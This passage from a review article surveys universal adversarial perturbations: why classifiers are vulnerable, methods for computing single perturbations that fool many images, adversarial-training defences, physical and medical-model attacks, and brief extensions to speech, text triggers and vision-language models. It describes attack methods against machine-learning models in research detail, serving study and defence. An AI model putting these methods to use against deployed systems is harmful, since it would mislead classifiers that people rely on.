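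Ilyas and colleagues use the term "non-robust features" for patterns that help predict the labels of new images but that a small perturbation can change. The faint brightness clue in the EPFL group's 2015 line task is a simple example. The EPFL researchers attributed the vulnerability to classifiers being too inflexible to use the line itself. On Ilyas and colleagues' account, training can lead even a flexible classifier to use the brightness, because it improves accuracy. The account also explains why a perturbation made for one network can fool another, since networks trained on the same data can learn the same non-robust features.

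The experiment shows that perturbations can contain predictive features, but not that every adversarial example does. The review also criticises the loose use of "robust" and "non-robust" features as labels for the different ways ordinary and robust classifiers separate the data. It suggests that causal statistics, which distinguishes real causes from accidental associations, could provide a stricter definition.

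### Boundaries that follow the data

The EPFL group reached a similar conclusion by changing the training data and measuring how the boundary moved. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues first trained a network on artificial 100-dimensional points. The two classes differed along one direction, and the other 99 dimensions contained only noise. The network separated new points perfectly. The median distance from these points to the boundary was 2.5 along the useful direction and 12.4 in the other 99 dimensions, although the network had enough parameters to form a far more complicated boundary.

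For real images, they used the discrete cosine transform, which breaks a picture into patterns from coarse (low frequencies) to fine (high frequencies). They ran DeepFool within one frequency band at a time. For MNIST and ImageNet networks, the boundary was close along low frequencies and far along high ones. For CIFAR-10 networks, the distance was more even across frequencies.

The decision boundary lay close to the images in low-frequency directions, a pattern that could have come from the network design. To test this, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and retrained the networks. On MNIST and ImageNet, the close directions moved to the high frequencies, though the new pattern was not an exact mirror image of the old one. The design and training method had not changed, so the change in the data must have caused the shift.

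They also removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images. A network trained on these filtered images had decision boundaries far from the images in high-frequency directions, and it still classified 89.7% of the original test images correctly, about 3 percentage points fewer than an ordinary network. An ordinary network classified only 27.5% of filtered images correctly. Training an ordinary network on the filtered images for a few more epochs also moved its boundaries far away in the high-frequency directions, so the nearby boundaries had lasted only as long as the training data supported them.

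Another artificial task tested which of two available features a network uses. The classes lay at $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ along one direction. They alternated every 10 units along another, so a boundary with several parallel sheets could stay 5 units from every point. When $\epsilon$ was below 0.2, the network used the alternating pattern and almost ignored the simpler direction. When $\epsilon$ reached about 0.5, the network switched abruptly to the simpler direction, which reduced the possible distance to the boundary from 5 to about 0.5.

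The result fits poorly with the low-flexibility hypothesis of 2015. The network was flexible enough for the robust solution and had learned it when $\epsilon$ was smaller, but training favoured the simpler, more fragile one. However, the 2015 paper had suggested that training might fail to find a robust classifier within a flexible family.

Adversarial training also changed the decision boundary in directions where the perturbations were very small. On CIFAR-10, the training perturbations were concentrated in low frequencies, but the distance to the boundary grew most in high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues concluded that small changes to the training images can hide some features from the network, which then stops using them.

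They measured all these distances with DeepFool because they expected other attacks to find very similar perturbations. DeepFool often overstates the distance on deep networks, so the exact values are uncertain. This error probably didn't produce the swap experiment's result, because it would have had to move from one end of the frequency range to the other when the data did.

### Conflicts and distinctive predictions

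The explanations differ in what they predict, and each has its own difficulty:

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared curved directions | Random vectors from one small subspace fool a network on most images | Does not explain why training produces these directions |
| Boundary tilting | Better regularisation can remove the strongest adversarial examples without loss of accuracy | The vulnerable directions of deep networks also work on test images |
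| Smooth generator | Every classifier, including a person, has the same upper limit | Measured distances are far below the limit |
| Errors in noise | The error rate in Gaussian noise gives the distance to the boundary | An adversarially trained MNIST network breaks the link |
| Directions used to classify | Suppressing the vulnerable directions lowers accuracy | Future networks might use other directions |
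| Fragile features | A network can learn real classes from perturbations with wrong labels | "Feature" has no precise definition |
| Boundaries that follow the data | Changing the data moves the close directions | The distances come from DeepFool |

Many of these explanations are compatible because they concern different stages. A smooth generator would limit how robust any boundary could be, the features in the data influence which boundary training produces, and the noise formula relates two properties of that boundary. The shared curved directions that the EPFL group found may be the geometric form that fragile features take in a trained network.

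The tilting and fragile-features explanations conflict over which directions are vulnerable. Tilting implies that the boundary should be closest along directions where the data vary little and the variation carries no information about the class. On MNIST and ImageNet, however, the boundary is closest along low frequencies, where images vary most. The evidence from CIFAR-10 is less clear. Networks trained on it have close boundaries along high frequencies, but removing those frequencies from the training images lowers accuracy by only about 3 points, so the features there are useful but mostly dispensable.

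The explanations also differ on whether robustness must reduce accuracy. The tilting explanation suggests that networks can avoid the strongest adversarial examples without losing accuracy, whereas Jetley and colleagues expect a loss for as long as networks rely on the same directions. The CIFAR-10 results of 2026 fit the second view, since robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. But the gap has narrowed with better training and more data, so it may not be permanent.

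Ford and colleagues treat the boundary as flat, which also conflicts with the 2026 measurements by Paiton and colleagues, who found nearby boundary points in many perpendicular directions around each image. The noise formula can still be accurate because most directions are nearly flat, but it doesn't account for the bends that universal perturbations may depend on. Paiton and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks, which shows the effect of the training method but not of the features in the data. Measuring curvature in networks trained on frequency-swapped images would test whether the curved directions also depend on the data.

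## 2017–2026: universal perturbations in later research

The EPFL algorithm of 2016 was slow and worked best with thousands of images. Other groups soon found faster ways to compute universal perturbations, proposed a different explanation for them and trained networks to resist them. Researchers also found similar perturbations for speech and text.

### Four ways to compute a universal perturbation

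Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, tried to disturb a hidden layer instead of the final label. A small perturbation $\varepsilon$ changes the output of layer $i$ by about $J_i(x)\,\varepsilon$, where the Jacobian $J_i(x)$ is the matrix of the layer's derivatives with respect to the pixel values. They looked for the one $\varepsilon$ that causes the largest total change over a batch of images:

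$$\max_\varepsilon \sum_j \|J_i(x_j)\,\varepsilon\|_q^q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\varepsilon\|_\infty = 10 .$$

With Euclidean lengths, the solution is the leading singular vector of the stacked Jacobians, which can be found by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The matrix for 64 images would fill about 30 terabytes, so the method computes only its products with vectors. With 64 images, the perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 52% of the ImageNet validation images, VGG-19 on 60% and ResNet-50 on 44%. EPFL's code, given 128 images, took about ten minutes to reach roughly 20%. But more images barely raised the singular vectors' fooling rate, which levelled off at about 63%, whereas EPFL's perturbations kept improving. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) adds a limit on how many pixels may change.

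Generator networks turn random values into perturbations. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017), Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues fed one fixed random pattern to a generator, scaled its output to the permitted size and added it to images. They trained the generator to worsen the target network's errors, leaving the target itself unchanged. The perturbations fooled VGG-16 on 83.7% of images and VGG-19 on 80.1%, slightly more than EPFL's. The method could also push images toward a chosen label. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017) had proposed a similar generator a few months earlier. *NAG* (2017) trains a generator to produce many different universal perturbations by rewarding dissimilar effects inside the target network. All of these methods use images from the original training set and require training a second network.

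An attacker without the training images can still use methods that need only the target network's parameters. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* traces these methods back to Fast Feature Fool (2017), by Mopuri, Garg and Babu, which looks for a perturbation that makes the units in every layer respond as strongly as possible. It fooled VGG-16 on 47% of images and VGG-19 on 44%, compared with 8% to 9% for random noise of the same maximum size. A 2018 method by Mopuri and other colleagues first makes substitute images by starting from noise and changing the pixels until the network classifies the result with high confidence as, for example, a goldfish. Perturbations from a generator trained on these substitutes fooled VGG-16 on 72% of images and VGG-19 on 73%.

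The simplest approach is to treat the perturbation like a network's parameters and improve it by gradient steps on small batches of images. Shafahi and colleagues maximised the average training loss this way, but capped each image's loss so that a few images could not dominate the average. Without a cap, an image whose correct class has a probability of one in a billion has a loss of 20.7, about as much as thirty images at a probability of one half. With 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and an ℓ∞ limit of 8, they cut a Wide ResNet's accuracy from 95.2% to about 13%. On ImageNet, their method was 13 times as fast as EPFL's. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, used a similar procedure with a loss based on differences between class scores, and reached fooling rates over 90% on VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

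The table compares fooling rates on ImageNet for an ℓ∞ limit of 10. Most of the figures come from the 2021 survey.

| Method | Images used | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPFL algorithm (2016) | 10,000 from ImageNet | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% |
| Singular vectors | 64 from ImageNet | 52% | 60% | |
| Generator (Poursaeed and colleagues) | ImageNet | 83.7% | 80.1% | |
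| Generator (*NAG*) | ImageNet | 77.6% | 83.8% | 87.2% |
| Fast Feature Fool | None | 47.1% | 43.6% | |
| Substitute images and generator | None | 71.6% | 72.8% | 60.7% |
| Direct optimisation (Zhang and colleagues) | ImageNet | 94.3% | 95.0% | 90.1% |
| Direct optimisation (Zhang and colleagues) | Other photographs | 92.2% | 91.6% | 79.9% |

Direct optimisation clearly leads, but small differences in this table mean little. Kühne and Tödtli got much lower rates on both VGG networks when they repeated the EPFL experiment, so details of the implementation can matter as much as the choice of method. The survey shares several authors with the paper that introduced the top-scoring method. That paper describes its measure as the share of misclassified images, which would include images the network gets wrong even without a perturbation. If Zhang and colleagues computed it that way, their figures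 are somewhat too high as fooling rates.

### The perturbation as a feature, the image as noise

EPFL researchers attributed universal perturbations to correlations among the decision boundary's normal vectors in 2016, and to shared directions along which the boundary curves in 2017. Zhang and colleagues proposed an explanation that does not involve the boundary. In their view, a universal perturbation contains strong features of its own, and the image it is added to acts like background noise.

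Their evidence comes from comparing a network's scores for an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two. With a thousand classes, each input produces a list of a thousand scores. They computed the correlation between the list for the sum and the list for each part, where 1 means the lists rise and fall together and 0 means they are unrelated.

To check the measure, they first added pairs of ordinary photographs. For 445 of 1,000 pairs, VGG-19 gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96% of these cases it was the photograph with the higher correlation. They also tested weak Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. As expected, the noisy image's scores still correlated strongly with the original's, at 0.91.

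They then computed a universal perturbation that makes VGG-19 label images "sea lion". The network's scores for an image with this perturbation added had a correlation close to zero with its scores for the image alone, and a much higher correlation with its scores for the perturbation alone. For a universal perturbation without a chosen label, the perturbation's scores also had the higher correlation, but by a smaller margin. For perturbations made for a single image, the image's scores had the higher correlation even though the label changed, so the perturbation worked only in combination with that image.

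This result follows partly from the task, because a perturbation that makes the classifier label nearly every image a sea lion must produce scores that depend little on the image. It is more informative that the perturbation produces similar scores without any image. Human observers can also make out sea lion shapes in it, and Poursaeed and colleagues had seen a bird-like pattern in one of their perturbations, although they had not targeted a bird class.

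Zhang and colleagues also predicted that, if images are only noise to the perturbation, the choice of images used to compute it should hardly matter. They replaced ImageNet with three other photograph collections, and the fooling rates barely changed, but white images and Gaussian noise worked less well. The perturbation therefore does not depend on the particular objects in the photographs, though it seems to depend on some of the structure that photographs share.

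The "sea lion" feature is also largely specific to one network. The perturbation computed for ResNet-152 changed the labels of 55% of images on VGG-16, but only 1.6% were then labeled sea lions. Between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have similar designs, the share labeled sea lions was 14% in one direction and 45% in the other. For every other pair of networks, it was below 2%. A feature that all ImageNet networks had learned to associate with sea lions should have transferred better.

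The feature view is compatible with flat boundaries. Suppose a linear classifier with three classes and no constant terms gives an image the scores (6, 1, 2) and a perturbation the scores (0, 1, 9). The scores add up to (6, 2, 11), so the label changes from the first class to the third. The summed scores have a correlation of 0.13 with the image's scores and 0.85 with the perturbation's, which is roughly the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found. The classifier's boundaries are all flat, and the perturbation works because it points towards the third class across each of them, as in the 2016 account. The correlation experiment therefore cannot show that the geometric explanation is wrong.

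The feature view is harder to reconcile with the 2017 account of curved boundaries. If the boundary bends around the images, subtracting the perturbation should work about as well as adding it. But subtracting a pattern that resembles a sea lion inverts its colours, and the inverted pattern might not resemble one. Jetley and colleagues had found that subtraction often works for curved directions. Repeating their test with directly optimised perturbations would show whether these also depend on curvature.

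The 2021 survey adds that a faint perturbation can influence a network's output more than the image does because networks are highly sensitive to fine, high-frequency patterns. That fits poorly with EPFL's 2020 finding that the decision boundaries of ImageNet networks are closer to images along low-frequency directions than along high-frequency ones.

### Training against universal perturbations

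EPFL's attempt to retrain VGG-F on precomputed universal perturbations had left it vulnerable to new ones. Shafahi and colleagues instead updated the perturbation during training. At each step, they adjusted the network to lower its loss on perturbed images, then adjusted a single perturbation to raise that loss. Because they kept the perturbation from one batch to the next, it could grow stronger without a slow search at every step. Training took about twice as long as usual, and a version that updated the network and the perturbation at the same time added almost no time.

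The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the universal perturbation has an ℓ∞ limit of 8 and attacks the network after training.

| Training | Clean images | Universal perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Adversarial, fast gradient sign method | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Adversarial, projected gradient descent | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal adversarial | 93.5% | 91.8% |

Ordinary adversarial training with a strong attack also protects against universal perturbations, because an attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each image can also use the same one for all of them. But it prepares the network for a stronger attacker than necessary and lowers accuracy on clean images more than training against universal perturbations alone.

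In *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) split each batch into small groups and used projected gradient descent to compute one perturbation per group. With groups of one image, this is ordinary adversarial training. Larger groups make the perturbations more like universal ones and require about the same computation. They doubted that the single perturbation used by Shafahi and colleagues could adapt fast enough as the network changed, though the CIFAR-10 results above suggest that it adapted well enough there.

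They measured robustness as the smallest ℓ∞ norm at which a universal perturbation caused 75% errors. For a CIFAR-10 network without a defence, this was 14.9 brightness levels. With groups of 64, it rose to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy, and to 44.1 if they accepted a drop in accuracy from 93% to 90%. Ordinary adversarial training scored about 5 levels lower at the same accuracy. On 200 ImageNet classes, shared training raised the figure from 8.4 to 25.6, a size at which perturbations are plainly visible, while accuracy fell from 77.6% to 72.7%.

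Their tests on street scenes show where the defence is still vulnerable. The network had to label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on, a task called semantic segmentation. The table gives the perturbation size, in brightness levels, at which each attack succeeded on 95% of pixels.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Shared adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universal, any error | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |
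| Universal, producing a chosen scene | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
| Separate perturbation for each image, producing a chosen scene | about 3 | 11 | 5.9 |

Shared training was the better defence against universal perturbations but the worse one against perturbations made for a single image. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that a perturbation made for one image can erase that image's edges, whereas a universal one can only add new patterns, because it must work on images the attacker has not seen. Shared training mostly teaches the network to ignore added patterns. The values in the table are upper limits, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller perturbation.

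Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and add a second network, either to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier or to detect it. Mummadi and colleagues point out that these defences assume the attacker does not know about them. Detection is also harder if a perturbation affects only a few classes, because the system otherwise seems to work normally. The 2021 survey describes several attacks of this kind.

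### Outside the digital file

In all of these experiments, the network received the perturbation exactly as computed. A physical attacker might instead put a translucent sticker on the camera lens. In 2019, Li, Schmidt and Kolter did this with a small grid of dots that made a classifier mistake one chosen class for another. The sticker adds roughly the same pattern to every photograph, but it can sit at a slight angle, and its contrast changes with the light.

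Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, simulated such changes by transforming the perturbation before adding it to ImageNet images. They counted a transformed perturbation as successful if it still fooled Inception-v3 on at least 60% of test images. Their method computes the perturbation under many random transformations and keeps improving it on each batch until it works under enough of them. The table gives the share of random transformations under which the perturbations succeeded.

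| Transformation | EPFL algorithm | Xu and Singh |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotation by up to 20° | 0.0% | 93.2% |
| Small shifts | 35.9% | 97.1% |
| Slight rotation, scaling and changes of brightness and contrast | 22.3% | 96.1% |
| Rotation by up to 10° with shifts, shearing, scaling and changes of brightness and contrast | 0.0% | 86.4% |

A standard universal perturbation is therefore fragile, but an attacker can correct this in advance, even without knowing the exact distortion. Xu and Singh also computed perturbations using a general set of changes to colour, shape and frequency content, which a team including Frossard and Moosavi-Dezfooli had designed to make classifiers more robust. These perturbations still worked under 79% of simulated fog distortions and 73% of JPEG compressions, although neither was used to compute them. Perturbations computed only for fog worked under 95% of fog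 distortions but only 4% of JPEG compressions.

Xu and Singh didn't print any stickers, so their results don't include the effects of a real printer and lens. They also don't cover a pattern placed on an object in the scene, whose size and angle change as the camera moves. Adversarial training worked well against their attack, reducing the share of surviving perturbations on CIFAR-10 to 0.2%, with 83.5% accuracy on clean images. Training against their own perturbations left 0.4% surviving, with 90.1% clean accuracy.

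### Newer vision models

Most of the networks in the early experiments were convolutional, meaning they apply small filters across the whole picture. Many current vision models are transformers, which split a picture into patches and compare the patches with each other. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites several studies in which universal attacks designed for convolutional networks had limited success on transformers. Similarly, Xu and Singh's perturbation for Inception-v3 survived 35% of transformations on a vision transformer, against 86% on Inception-v3 itself. But a perturbation computed for the transformer itself survived 88.5%, so the architecture offers little protection against an attacker who has the model's parameters.

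Recent results from medicine are more worrying. Hospitals and researchers increasingly analyse tissue images with foundation models, large networks that turn an image into a list of features for many tasks. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a single model, UNI2-h, and no class labels to compute one faint pattern that, when added to an image, changes the model's features as much as possible. They then tested the pattern on new images of nine tissue types, using a linear classifier to predict the tissue type from the features. Accuracy with UNI2-h fell to 12.3%, barely above the 11% expected from guessing. The same pattern reduced accuracy from 97.2% to 25.5% with Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% with Prov-GigaPath, although they had not used either model to compute it. On tissue images from a different collection,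 accuracy fell by about 20% across the models.

The perturbed images' features formed a tight cluster, as one would expect if the pattern influenced them more than the original images did. But Wang and colleagues found that the wrong predictions were spread over all the tissue types, with no dominant label of the kind EPFL researchers had seen in 2016.

### Sound, text and language

Speech was the easiest extension because a recording, like an image, is a list of numbers that an attacker can change slightly. According to the 2021 survey, two groups adapted the EPFL algorithm in 2019 to find a single sound that disrupts recognition of many recordings. The main new difficulty was that a room distorts sound on its way to the microphone. Xie and colleagues simulated this distortion while computing the perturbation, which made it considerably more effective in tests with 109 speakers.

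Text differs from images because words are discrete. In 2019, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard worked with Behjati and Baghshah on one of the first universal attacks on text, a fixed sequence of words that sharply lowers a classifier's accuracy when added to any sentence. Wallace and colleagues found similar sequences that push a model towards a particular prediction. Readers easily notice these sequences because they usually make no sense, so later work looked for natural phrases with the same effect. Researchers have also found inputs that alter the behaviour of chat models across many requests.

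In text, as in images, one change can work for many inputs, but the geometry mostly does not carry over. A word is either in a sentence or not, so text has no counterpart to a pixel change too small to see, and there is no smooth boundary between two sentences whose curvature one could measure. Gao and Oates came closest to the original idea in 2019 by adding a small vector to the numbers a network uses to represent each word. The geometric theory could in principle apply there, but an attacker who can only type text cannot add such a vector.

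Models that combine images and language still take pixels as input, so small continuous changes remain possible. But these models output sentences or actions, which a single boundary between two labels can't describe. *CaptionFool* (2026) builds on the EPFL algorithm to attack models that write image captions, and *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) applies universal attacks to models that control robots. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (April 2026) reported that nobody had yet evaluated universal attacks on driving systems based on vision-language models, even though an attacker who puts a pattern on a road sign may not know which model a passing car uses.
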